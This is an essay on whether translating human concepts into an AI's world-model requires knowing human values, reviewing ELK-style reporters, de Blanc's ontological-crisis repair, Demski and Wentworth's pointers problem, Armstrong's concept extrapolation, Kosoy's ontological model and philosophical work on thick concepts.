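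One can fix this with a weaker assumption, that a suitable predictor can be found as long as at least one "yes" case remains outside the easy set. When the procedure stops, no such cases are left, so the boundary contains every "yes" case and no others, and all its answers are correct. But the people running the procedure could not tell whether it had stopped because it was finished or because they had failed to find a predictor that existed.

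The proof also doesn't show that the procedure ever reaches a fixed point, as Flint and colleagues acknowledge. A commenter on their post gives the example of identifying whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. Suppose the easy set contains simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. In each round, the identifier learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, so it can classify short essays followed by one space, then two, and so on. Every round adds correct answers, but the procedure never reaches a longer essay made of actual words.

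In reply, one author suggested requiring each round to settle some percentage of the remaining cases. If each round settled 10 per cent of the remaining "yes" cases, only about 0.5 per cent would be left after 50 rounds. This requirement is much stronger than finding one new case, so it is less surprising that something strange follows from it.

Another difficulty is that no real reporter is perfectly conservative, and a wrong "yes" becomes a training label in the next round. If each new label independently had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 labels would contain at least one error about 63 per cent of the time. The proposed remedy is to train several reporters on different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, and accept only the cases on which they all agree. If their errors were independent, two reporters that were each wrong 1 per cent of the time would both be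 wrong only once in 10,000 cases. A commenter objected that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent, and described an infinite family of different predictors that are no more reliable together than alone. This objection seems right, and the reporters would also learn from the same human labels, so they might all extend the concept in the same wrong direction.

Flint and colleagues say that they have no formal impossibility result. They also don't offer the procedure as a way to build a reporter, since they doubt that repeating it could work. They see that as a reason to doubt that the identifier could exist.

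### Extrapolating forever or knowing when to stop

The argument that values are needed is a less formal dilemma. If the identifier keeps extrapolating, it will eventually reach situations in which people would revise their concepts. The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" then becomes something like "Is this way of extending 'diamond' good enough for our purposes?", and answering that requires detailed knowledge of people's values. If the identifier stops before that point, it has to recognise situations that would make people revise their concepts if they understood them. Flint and colleagues argue that this also requires knowledge of values, because people have most reason to revise concepts that no longer serve their goals. But the labels answered only factual questions, so it is unclear how the identifier would have acquired that knowledge.

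One commenter traced the apparent paradox to a change in what C means. The definitions limit C to cases with objective answers, but the reporter in the dilemma seems to be handling a larger set, including cases where the meaning of the question depends on what people want. If someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault when it is no longer clear what counts as the vault, the reporter might have to work out that she really wants to know whether she can still spend the diamond. The commenter thought such cases should never have been in C.

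This reply succeeds against the formal argument. If every case in C has an answer that doesn't depend on values, a procedure that finds them all produces no information about values. If C also includes cases that do depend on values, the assumption that one can always find a suitable predictor already contains the surprising conclusion.

But the reply doesn't explain how a reporter would know that a plan had taken it outside C. Flint and colleagues assume that people can recognise easy cases, but they give no way to recognise members of C. Outside C, there may be no true answer, so the promise that every "yes" is correct has no meaning. An AI that searches through strange plans may well end up outside C, so the problem of knowing when to stop remains.

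### The dog and the diamond

Flint and colleagues give a more troubling example in reply to a commenter who thinks the easy set might contain enough information to show when to stop. Suppose an AI planning surgery on someone's dog finds a plan that would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work normally. But many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a body made of the wrong ones couldn't use any food on Earth, so the dog would starve.

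If the owner asks only "Will the dog be healthy?", she would want the reporter to refuse to answer, or to say no. But she may never have heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed, and her labelled examples wouldn't cover it. Even in an autopsy, the dog's organs might all look normal. The reporter has to learn that reflecting a dog is fatal but moving or rotating it is harmless, even though the training data can't include every position. Flint and colleagues think this would require knowing what people value about the dog.

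A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would bother nobody. They think this is because reflection doesn't change the qualities people value in a diamond. They expect that if someone programmed the reporter to treat every reflection as too large a change, another example of the same kind would turn up.

The contrast between the dog and the diamond is partly physical, though. A perfect diamond crystal has the same arrangement of atoms as its mirror image, so reflecting the stone changes almost nothing measurable, while reflecting a dog changes how its body reacts with nearly everything it eats. A reporter could detect this difference without knowing what people want from dogs or diamonds. It could refuse to answer whenever a plan changes how a thing interacts with its normal surroundings, which would exclude the mirror-image dog and allow the mirror-image diamond.

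Such a rule would also exclude vaccination, which changes how a dog's body reacts to a virus. To allow vaccination, the reporter would have to know which changes matter. Sugar is a better example of how the right way to extend a concept can depend on a person's purposes. Mirror-image glucose tastes much like ordinary glucose, but the human body can't use it for energy. Someone on a diet might happily count it as sugar, while a lost hiker with nothing else to eat would say it wasn't real sugar. They could agree on all the chemical facts and still disagree about whether to call it sugar.

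### Whether another factual question helps

The owner could have avoided the disaster by asking whether the dog would be able to eat food from Earth. The reporter could answer this ordinary factual question without knowing her values. Flint and colleagues accept this, but point out that she has to think of asking it. An owner who knows nothing about left- and right-handed molecules has no reason to ask.

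But she doesn't need to anticipate the cause. She could ask whether the dog will be alive and active a year from now. The answer would be no if the dog was going to die of starvation, an infection, or a slow poison that nobody had heard of. She knows she wants a living dog, so she can supply the information about values herself. She lacks knowledge of chemistry, which the predictor has. So for this dog, asking another factual question removes the need for the reporter to know her values.

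The approach becomes less reliable as the number of possible problems grows. The dog might live for years but no longer recognise her, or be in constant pain without showing it. She can ask about both, but she can't be sure her list of questions is complete. A list certain to include everything she would care about would come close to specifying her values, at least about dogs.

An AI could help by suggesting questions, but it would need some idea of what she would want to know. She could also ask a single broad question, such as "Would I object to this plan if I understood everything about it?" This is a factual question about her, but a correct answer would depend on her values. Miles's argument is strongest here, because even though the reporter can answer each narrow question without values, something has to ensure that those questions cover what matters.

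### Reporters that may answer "ambiguous"

Another commenter argued that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could recognise the easy cases, solve some hard but clear ones and answer "ambiguous" to the rest, such as when a plan takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together. An AI that looked for a plan with a clear "yes" could still keep the diamond safe. Similarly, people can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules counts as a person.

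The authors had told the same commenter that avoiding their puzzle means rejecting one of three assumptions, and that none is easy to give up. If the question has no true answers, there is nothing for a safety guarantee to refer to. The reporter can memorise its labels if it doesn't have to generalise, and can answer at random if it doesn't have to be conservative.

The "ambiguous" reply avoids this problem by giving up only part of the first assumption, since clear cases still have true answers and only the others lack them. The reporter still generalises to clear cases that people couldn't label, and it remains conservative if the AI treats "ambiguous" as "no". Safety therefore doesn't require an answer to every case, so a reporter need not extrapolate forever. But the commenter admitted that there might be no test for whether a case is ambiguous, so the reply doesn't refute the claim that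 knowing when to stop takes values.

Flint and colleagues have a good argument that it takes values to stop extending a concept at exactly the right point, since that point depends on when people would want to change their concepts. A reporter that stops much earlier may need far less information about values. For the diamond, it could answer "yes" only if the same carbon atoms stay in the vault throughout, bonded in the same arrangement. People can see that this is enough without knowing why they value diamonds. The rule would still cover many plans too complicated for people to follow, if the reporter could find carbon atoms in the predictor's ontology.

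This also answers Flint and colleagues, who say that critics can't rely on a fixed outer limit alone and must explain why the identifier would stop even when the predictor contains an excellent candidate for the concept. "All organs working normally" is an excellent candidate for "healthy", since it fits every dog the owner has seen. A strict rule could reject it because the mirror-image dog contains molecules that no healthy dog has had. But the same rule would reject any plan to treat the dog with a newly invented drug.

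Another reply is that the repeated procedure may settle on a smaller set of safe cases. The commenter who proposed this thinks the training examples have a natural "closure", a larger set of cases that definitely don't go too far. It would include anything that follows logically from the examples. There also seem to be many cases where people can't follow what happened but it is perfectly clear whether the diamond is in the vault. The commenter thinks these are the main cases ELK is meant to solve.

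The reply is plausible for diamonds. Logic alone wouldn't get the reporter very far, because labels for two plans imply nothing about a third without a further premise. But that premise can be factual, such as that a diamond stays where it is unless something moves or destroys it. The reply is less successful for "healthy", because the owner's examples don't establish which changes to a body preserve health. Flint and colleagues find it surprising that the procedure might reach a point where no prediction task could settle even one more case. That would be an obstacle only if the procedure were meant to go as far as possible, and designers can stop it earlier.

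A more flexible reporter could look for properties that have always gone together in the labels and refuse to answer when they separate. A commenter suggested that if every paraglider pilot in the training data was either licensed and experienced or neither, the reporter could notice that the foreign pilot was different and decline to classify him. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. But the same commenter pointed out that if the unlicensed beginners happened to be called John, Sarah and Kelly, the labels would fit a rule about names equally well, and a reporter that took such rules seriously would refuse to classify almost anyone new.

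The reporter therefore needs some way to tell important differences from trivial ones. Predictive usefulness is a partial guide, because a pilot's experience helps predict accidents and his name doesn't. But many differences help predict something without mattering to anyone. In their reply, Flint and colleagues say that people want a warning when a case is "out of distribution with respect to our values".

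The commenter also cited image generators as evidence that a network can generalise safely, since they can produce convincing new faces without producing things that aren't faces. Someone else replied that a network good at generating faces may be bad at recognising them, because people can construct images that look nothing like faces but that the network rates as likely. This matters for a reporter, which has to judge plans it didn't produce. An AI that searches for plans that get a clear "yes" from the reporter will tend to find cases where the reporter is confidently wrong.

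The safety of steering towards clear cases therefore depends on how well the reporter can recognise them. ARC's policy of rejecting any plan that makes the questions difficult has the same limitation. Designers could ban very sophisticated plans, but Flint and colleagues warn that their AI would then fall behind systems with laxer safety rules. A reporter that knows nothing about values can be safe if it refuses often enough, but each refusal may rule out a plan that people would have wanted.

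### Where the information could come from

Several commenters thought the repeated procedure was impossible for the simpler reason that it would create information out of nothing. Someone who has already drawn every justified conclusion from a set of labels can't learn more by labelling new cases with those conclusions. Flint and colleagues agree, but reply that nobody knows how much the original labels imply. If the labels already contain enough information to extend the concept all the way, the rounds might just be steps in a long calculation that extracts it.

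Another commenter suggested a more direct argument that needs no repetition. It compares two situations in which people give the same labels but the correct answer to some new case differs. In the first, the dog's owner uses "healthy" to mean that all the organs work. In the second, she means that the dog can live a normal life on ordinary food. Every dog in her training examples fits both meanings or neither, so the labels are identical. The mirror-image dog is healthy only in the first sense. A reporter that must never give a wrong "yes" has to answer "no" in both situations, even if the owner in the first would have accepted "yes".

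The authors objected that this reasoning would make all machine learning impossible. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs could always have a slightly different distinction in mind, yet classifiers work well in practice. People also learn each other's concepts from very few examples and can often tell when someone has understood.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because ordinary classifiers aren't guaranteed to be right every time. Flint and colleagues make the same point elsewhere when they explain that an impossibility result for their identifier would not affect statistical learning. If the identifier must be guaranteed never to be wrong, the argument from two situations holds unless something rules one of them out, such as further labels or knowledge of what people usually mean and why they ask. This argument is the clearest version of Miles's claim. It shows that the labels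 need supplementing in cases like the dog's, but not that the supplement must be a full account of human values.

When the authors asked where the information about values had come from, one commenter answered that it came from the assumptions. Anyone who assumes that a question has a true answer in every case, and that the reporter will never give a wrong "yes", has already assumed that the concept extends correctly. This is a fair answer to the formal puzzle, but it doesn't help anyone build a reporter that never gives a wrong "yes".

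Flint and colleagues limit their conclusion to a machine that extends human words using only a finite set of labels from situations people understand. They see no reason why people couldn't study an AI's world-model piece by piece and find their own concepts in it. An uploaded human, meaning a computer simulation of a person's brain, could also learn a fundamentally new physics, decide what should count as a diamond and answer a person's question with "yes" or "no". The person would trust the answer because the upload shares her values.

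A predictor might fall between the bare labels and the upload, since only the labels have to be free of values. Like a language model trained on human writing, the predictor can learn from its data what people want, for example from footage of people choosing food for their dogs and mourning the ones that die. A reporter could use that knowledge to extend "healthy" as the owner would. But it would first have to find the knowledge in the predictor, and labels from familiar situations may fit several candidates for it, just as they may for "healthy".

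## What to do when a valued thing has no counterpart in the better model

Some concepts fail even in familiar surroundings because nothing in the world corresponds to them, unlike the mirror-image dog owner's concept of health, which works for every dog she has met. In Wentworth's example, a person wants ghosts to be happy. An AI with a better world-model would find no ghosts in it, so it isn't obvious what the AI should do for that person.

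Many readers of Wentworth's 2020 post saw no difficulty in caring about the happiness of ghosts, even if ghosts don't exist. If there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. Someone can also doubt that ghosts exist and still want them to be happy if they do. An AI that shared this wish might waste some effort on beings that don't exist, but people do that too, and it does little harm.

These replies work as long as ghosts are a small part of what she cares about. In Demski's follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, they are a large part. She and almost everyone she knows try to please their ancestors' ghosts, and they say people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives because the ancestors want this. Learning that there are no ghosts would put her in an ontological crisis. A LessWrong entry, *Ontological crisis*, gives the more familiar example of a believer who loses faith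 in God, finds that her goals no longer make sense and has to rebuild her preferences around a new view of the world.

### De Blanc's procedure

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc proposes an automatic repair for agents with small models. The agent starts with a model, O₀, and a utility function, U, that its programmers defined on the states of O₀. It then adopts a new model, O₁, but U is not defined on the states of O₁.

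Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a signal from its sensors. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. Both models use the same actions and signals and differ only in their hidden states.

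The repair is a map φ, which assigns to each new state s a probability distribution over the old states t that it might correspond to. The new utility function is the average of the old utilities:

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summed over the old states t

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on what anyone calls their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to matching their states one to one. He therefore adds a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. To test the old model, one translates a new state into old terms, works out what an action would do there and translates the result back. The answer should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same signals. Following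 his description, φ and φ⁻¹ should make this quantity as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of each table. The two sums compare predictions about hidden states, and the other two terms compare predictions about signals.

De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, settled on several different solutions. The best one gave this map:

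| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The match is imperfect because a four-place corridor can't fully reproduce the movements in a five-place one. Stepping right from the middle of the new corridor always takes the agent to place 4, but the translated prediction gives place 4 a probability of only 36 per cent and the right end 50 per cent. The goal survives because the agent can see the ends of the corridor, and those signals link the old right end to the new one.

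### What the procedure leaves open

De Blanc's criterion is value-neutral because the utility function plays no part in choosing φ. An agent that wanted to avoid the right end would get the same map as one that wanted to reach it. But the agent may still end up with a goal it wasn't meant to have. In a corridor of four places, "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" pick out the same place and give the same utility function. In a corridor of five, they pick out different places. De Blanc considers the first reading natural and the second a stretch, but the procedure has no information about which one the programmers meant. It therefore gives the same answer for both, which can't be right for both.

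The procedure also never reports that a match has failed. Suppose the old model has two states, one in which the ghosts are content and one in which they are angry. Lighting incense makes them content, not lighting it makes them angry, and neither state affects anything the agent can observe. The new model has no ghosts and only one state. The map has to divide this state between "content", with probability p, and "angry", with probability 1 − p. The quantity to be minimised is then

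−2 log p − 2 log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is one half. The agent concludes that the ghosts are, in effect, half content whatever it does, and it stops lighting incense. If it had a second way to please them, such as leaving out food, the same calculation would make them two-thirds content. Nothing in the new model has changed, only the number of actions in the old one that affected the ghosts.

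If a designer tried to catch such cases by limiting how bad a match may be, a limit strict enough to reject the ghosts would also reject the corridor. The minimum of the quantity above is 4 bits for the ghosts, while de Blanc's published tables give about 10 bits for the corridor. Dividing by the number of columns compared gives 0.44 bits for the ghosts and 0.37 for the corridor, which hardly separates them.

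Suppose that in the old model angry ghosts rattle the shutters, while the new model attributes the rattling to a loose hinge. The signals then force the map to match "angry ghosts" with "loose hinge", so the agent tries to look after its ancestors by mending the window. The match preserves the role the ghosts played in the agent's predictions, but mending the window does nothing to address a person's worry about her dead grandmother.

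One critic objected to how the procedure transfers utility to the new model. An agent might want to get as far as possible along a line that it models as having ten positions but that turns out to have a hundred. If the map assigns ten new positions to each old one, utility rises in steps, and the agent gains nothing by moving forward within a step. De Blanc's maps are probabilistic and can smooth out the steps, but they don't have to. The critic would keep the average utility of each old position the same and choose among the possible new utility functions by "meta-preferences", such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. He thought that the agent's designers would have to supply these preferences, since they can't be derived from mathematics alone. That would bring some information about values into the repair.

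De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or actions change. This is a serious gap for translation between a person and an AI, because the two don't have the same body or senses.

### Leaving the repair to the person

De Blanc suggested that researchers find out how people reinterpret their values when their own models change. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai doubted that people have a good method to copy. He argued that people ordinarily think of themselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing. None of these is basic in physics, so someone whose values are about "me" or "other people" faces the same problem as a robot whose goals are about coins and whose new model contains only particles.

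Yudkowsky proposes a rule for such cases, which he calls "rescuing the utility function". New theories about what things are made of should not, by default, change what people value. Someone who cared about warmth when she thought heat was a fluid should still care about it when she learns that heat is the motion of molecules. He means this as a rule people ought to follow, not a description of what they do. The rule works well for heat, because the motion of molecules has the effects the fluid was supposed to have. It helps less with the ancestors, because nothing in the better model could be pleased or disappointed by their descendants.

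Demski thinks the repair has to follow the person's own standards. An AI that combined her utility function with its own beliefs would be a risky helper from her point of view. If it thought the moon was made of blue cheese, it could make plans she had good reason to distrust, even if it had her values exactly right. He would have the AI start from her prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing the evidence. She would lose nothing by this, because if the AI's model deserves her trust, an AI that reasoned from her prior would come to trust it too.

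Demski uses "her prior" to mean the prior that people would endorse on reflection. His view would sound alarming if it meant whatever she happens to believe, mistakes included. People often find that something they value doesn't exist in the way they had thought, and they have views about which responses are better or worse. He wants the AI to learn these views so that it handles such cases in ways that people trust.

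*The Pointers Problem* applies this to depression, for which an AI might have no variable because it models the symptoms as reinforcing one another. The AI would be a poor doctor if it used people's simpler model of a single hidden condition, and it should not aim merely to convince them that it has cured depression. Demski suggests asking whether people would judge that the AI's estimates follow the truth about depression. They might trust those estimates more than their own, just as they might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for her theory of the disorder. The AI should aim to match the truth as people conceive of it, rather than their estimates of it.

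The descendants of the ghosts are in a harder position, because they have no settled idea of what an accurate answer would be. Demski describes three ways in which someone might react:

- She might give up the explanations and keep the values, so that she still thinks lying is wrong and still doesn't murder her family.
- She might give up every value that she used to explain by ghosts, and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but little regard for truth, family or hard work.
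- She might go through her values one at a time, trying to work out which she would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted.

She couldn't decide which to choose by learning more about ghosts. An AI might predict her reaction perfectly and still not have an answer, because she may not trust her first reaction and want to know what she would think if she were wiser. The translation in this case depends on her values, and it would depend on a large part of them if nearly all of them involved the ghosts.

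Commenters doubted that real people are ever in this position. One pointed out that few of anyone's values depend on ghosts, whatever people say. A mother who explains her love for her children by the wishes of her ancestors would go on protecting them if she stopped believing. Another thought that, since no ghost ever caused anyone to light incense, people must light it for other reasons, perhaps because their neighbours do or because they like the smell, and some of those reasons may be things they value. Both points suggest that most people would react in the first way or the third. Judgement is still needed, because a person may be proud of one of these reasons and ashamed of another.

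Wentworth partly agrees. He still favours a general matching method that can report an error, but he concedes that the best solution would also need metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well, to handle the errors. He thought that a matching method and a few other tools would probably get an AI close enough to human values for its remaining mistakes to correct themselves, if it started with a decent model, but he would want the metaphilosophical tools before relying on that.

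After reading Demski's follow-up, Wentworth wrote that he had come to a similar view, that at some level an AI has to use models that people believe are good at tracking what they care about. They still disagree, mostly about how often that level matters. If Wentworth is right, a value-neutral method handles trees, cars and most other things, and people's standards for a good model are needed for ghosts. Demski would use those standards to decide whether to apply the method at all.

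### Concepts that split

Ghosts are an extreme case, since nothing in the better model corresponds to them. More often, the better model contains several things that each correspond to part of the old concept. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, calls this "model splintering" and the remedy "concept extrapolation".

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. Doctors used to define death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and went along with other signs, such as permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. An AI policeman with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing patients who had survived. Doctors now usually define death as the death of the brain, and they would have to change the definition again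 if they learned to rebuild brains.

Franklin and colleagues argue that all human concepts outside mathematics are collections of features that usually occur together, so any of these concepts may split when the features separate. They define concept extrapolation as extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. The definition doesn't specify how to measure meaning. Someone who fears death because it ends experience and someone who fears it because the body must be whole for burial would preserve different parts of the concept.

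*Model splintering formalism* defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution, so that a change of model can be described formally. Armstrong explained the idea in episode 18 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. One model of a gas might use the features pressure, volume and temperature, and another might use bouncing atoms. If there is only one kind of atom, the second model gives the same probabilities for pressure and volume as the first and adds detail. If there are several kinds, the probabilities may differ slightly, which means the first model contained an error. Almost any change of ontology can be written in this form, but Armstrong was unsure whether it was useful for anything beyond clear thinking, because it is easy to invent examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails.

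Armstrong thinks an old concept sometimes has a single correct extrapolation, but not always. Inertial mass had only one real successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Temperature has at least two, which are the physicist's quantity (the rate at which energy changes with entropy) and how hot or cold something feels. The ancient concepts of air and fire, as elements that explain how things move, have no real successor, although the prediction that a stone will sink in a pond has survived. Armstrong warns that physics makes the problem look easier than it is, because its approximate concepts had a simple reality beneath them. He doesn't think human values are approximations to any such essence.

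Armstrong uses legal equality as an example of an extrapolation that people had to construct. People have strong feelings about fairness, but those feelings often conflict and depend on how someone tells the story. The law turned some of them into a fairly simple principle and left others out. Armstrong thinks that if people discarded the principle and started again from the same feelings, they might arrive at something quite different. Both results could be good extrapolations. He adds that deciding what counts as good is itself a value judgement, and that the values behind it also have to be extrapolated.

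A computer can still find the ways in which a concept can split without knowing anyone's values. Armstrong describes a set of images that each show one digit above another. An image of two zeros is labelled "zero", and an image of two ones is labelled "one". People see that either the top digit or the bottom digit could explain the labels, but a computer could equally well use any of hundreds of small curves. If it then sees many unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits vary separately and that these are the two candidates worth considering. It still can't tell which one the person who wrote the labels would choose, because the unlabelled images contain no information about what anyone wants.

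An AI may not have to choose between the candidates. Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of a plan's scores on them. Suppose one plan scores 10 on the first candidate and 0.1 on the second, while another scores 4 on both. Adding the scores favours the first plan, by 10.1 to 8. Adding their natural logarithms favours the second, by about 2.8 to 0, because this method heavily penalises a very low score on either candidate. Armstrong expects many different trade-offs between human values to lead to very good worlds, so the exact weights may not matter much.

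Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong on AXRP, pointed out that someone who wants a high bank balance might in principle want it to be high only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and low after that. Past that length, this value is the exact opposite of always wanting a high balance, so no plan satisfies both. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour points to it. He also acknowledged that cautious mixing doesn't work for directly opposed values, and that he was using it as a placeholder for a fuller method.

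The method would partly help Demski's descendants. A descendant who keeps only pleasure and dancing places little value on honesty but has nothing against it, so a mixture of the first two reactions could protect honesty as well as pleasure and dancing. The third reaction is harder to include. If a descendant might decide that obedience to elders was a harmful product of the belief in ghosts, the AI should encourage obedience according to one candidate and discourage it according to another. She would have real reasons for either view, so the AI couldn't dismiss this conflict as it could the one about Bitcoin.

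### One basic model under every hypothesis

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, proposes a way to prevent the crisis. She thinks Wentworth's account leaves out that people learn. In her view, a person has many hypotheses about the world and shifts confidence among them, rather than having a single fixed world-model that later proves wrong. The person's utility function therefore has to make sense in all of those hypotheses from the start.

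Kosoy therefore begins with one basic model, which she calls the ontological model. It has a set of states, a starting state, a rule for how actions change the state and a reward r that depends on the state. The rule is deliberately incomplete. For each state and action it gives a set of allowed probability distributions where an ordinary model would give one. Every hypothesis h then has its own, usually richer, set of states, together with an interpretation map ι from those states to the basic ones. The reward under the hypothesis is

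r_h(s) = r(ι(s))

This has the same form as de Blanc's U′, but every hypothesis the agent considers already includes a map, so the agent does not have to find one after the old model fails. The map must also respect the basic rule, so that the basic model allows whatever the hypothesis predicts, once the prediction is translated into the basic model's terms.

Suppose the basic model contains food that is either in the cupboard or gone. One hypothesis describes the kitchen in terms of mice and another in terms of atoms. Each includes a way to tell whether the food is there. If the basic model fixed the chance of food disappearing overnight at 1 per cent, no evidence of mice could raise it. If it allows any chance from 0 to 100 per cent, both hypotheses fit. AIXI-atomic lacked this freedom because its hypotheses could contain only classical atoms.

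Kosoy agrees with Demski that an AI given such a goal should take over the person's prior as well as their reward, so that running the AI is rational from the person's point of view. Kosoy says the AI can still do better than the person because it has different ways to observe and act, which can include access to a programmable computer. Her framework therefore treats being cleverer than the person as a special case of having better equipment.

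The proposal assumes that people have a basic model that never changes. It also assumes that they act nearly as well as their prior allows, since otherwise an AI could not infer the prior and the reward from their behavior. If ghosts are in the basic model, the agent can never conclude that there are none. Every hypothesis has to include the ghosts in some state, and two hypotheses might match on everything observable while the ghosts are content in one and angry in the other. Kosoy leaves open how well an agent can be guaranteed to do when it can't tell such hypotheses apart.

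The proposal looks better if the basic model contains only things like pain, company and food, and people learn about ghosts the same way they learn about mice. Losing the belief would then be an ordinary change of mind, and the reward would stay defined throughout. But a believer who loses her faith and spends years working out what still matters to her doesn't seem to be looking up the answer in a model she has always had. She might be discovering how her basic values apply to a world without God, or she might be changing those values, and Kosoy's model can represent only the first possibility.

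## Whether ordinary factual concepts depend on values in people

The believer had trouble with her concepts only when her picture of the world changed, and the dog's owner had trouble with "healthy" only in a very strange case. Miles's claim that values affect how people revise their concepts is also about unfamiliar situations. But values might also affect how people use ordinary words in everyday situations. If so, a translator would need some information about values even for cases that people label easily. Philosophers have looked for this dependence in words such as "cruel", and psychologists in words that seem purely factual, such as "intentionally" and "cause".

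### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call "bad" a thin concept and "selfish" a thick one. Calling an act selfish tells the listener that someone put themselves ahead of others to some degree, while calling it bad tells them almost nothing about what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the term "thick concept" comes from a 1985 book by Bernard Williams, and other examples are "cruel", "generous", "rude" and "tactful". Many thick concepts belong to particular cultures. Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, lists "blasphemy" and "chivalry" alongside recent additions such as "gaslighting".

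Some philosophers think a thick concept can be divided into a description and an attitude. "Rude" might mean "causes offence by showing a lack of respect", combined with disapproval of it. A translator could then look for the description in an AI's world-model and leave the disapproval to people. The word "lewd" gives this idea some support, because a person who rejects traditional sexual morality can agree that something was an overt sexual display and still see nothing wrong with it.

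### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argued in 1981 that the division may be impossible. He imagined a close community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't share its outlook. If a factual description covered exactly the acts the community calls cruel, the outsider could learn it and apply "cruel" correctly to new acts without understanding what anyone has against cruelty. McDowell thought this implausible, so he doubted that such a description must exist.

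Examples that philosophers have offered since then show why he might be right. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's list of cruel acts, which includes kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. It is hard to say, without using the idea of cruelty, what these acts have in common and why a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't cruel. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing a young child chocolate might be cruel, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder after all. Further details could keep reversing the verdict.

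A natural reply is that cruelty must depend on the facts somehow. Two acts can't be alike in every factual respect and yet differ in cruelty. Write f(x) for a complete factual description of an act x. Then

if f(x) = f(y), x is cruel exactly when y is cruel

McDowell accepted this, but it guarantees only that an infinitely long table could list every possible description with the right verdict beside it. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) explains McDowell's point that the descriptions marked "cruel" may have nothing in common that anyone could state in factual terms, even with newly invented words. The acts would then be united only by being cruel, and philosophers call such a concept shapeless.

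A learner trained on labelled acts is in much the same position as the outsider. If it receives only factual descriptions and the labels "cruel" or "not cruel", it can memorise the acts it has seen, but if "cruel" is shapeless, it has no sound basis for classifying new ones. It could misjudge an ordinary birthday party, whereas the earlier arguments about diamonds and dogs needed exotic plans. Roberts notes, however, that McDowell did not prove that such concepts are shapeless. He wanted only to remove the assumption that they can't be.

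### Learning from finitely many examples

In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that there must be a pattern. They begin with how new facts change people's moral judgements. Someone hears that a man broke a promise and thinks he acted wrongly. She then learns that he had to break it to save a life, and decides that he acted rightly. When she hears that many more people died as a result, she goes back to her first view.

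Their main argument is about learning. Nobody meets every cruel act, yet people who have seen enough examples can classify new ones. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains that Jackson, Pettit and Smith take this ability as evidence that people have picked up something the examples share. It needn't be a single feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a concept without one is "game". A first game may share feature F₁ with a second, which shares F₂ with a third, which shares F₃ with a fourth. All four then have the property

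F₁ or F₂ or F₃

and a fifth game may have it too. This differs from the property of being one of those four games, which would be no help with a fifth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that words apply to things because of how the things are. If cruel acts were a random assortment at the factual level, it would be incredible that people apply the same word to them so consistently.

Tsu collects several objections, including Jay Garfield's argument that a pattern simple enough for people to learn should be simple enough for someone to state, and nobody has stated the pattern for "game", let alone "cruel". This objection is less convincing than it was in 2000, because neural networks can learn patterns that are too long to state. A network trained on labelled photographs can recognise dogs by a rule that involves millions of numbers and that no one could write out in words.

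Two other objections offer different accounts of what people learn. According to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people learn the features of typical examples, which is why they recognize robins as birds faster than they recognize penguins as birds. In John Horty's account, people learn rules of thumb with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. Both accounts count against the idea that all birds share some feature that people learn to recognize. But neither supports McDowell much, because resemblance to a robin and a list of flightless species are both factual, and a learner with no interest in birds could use either.

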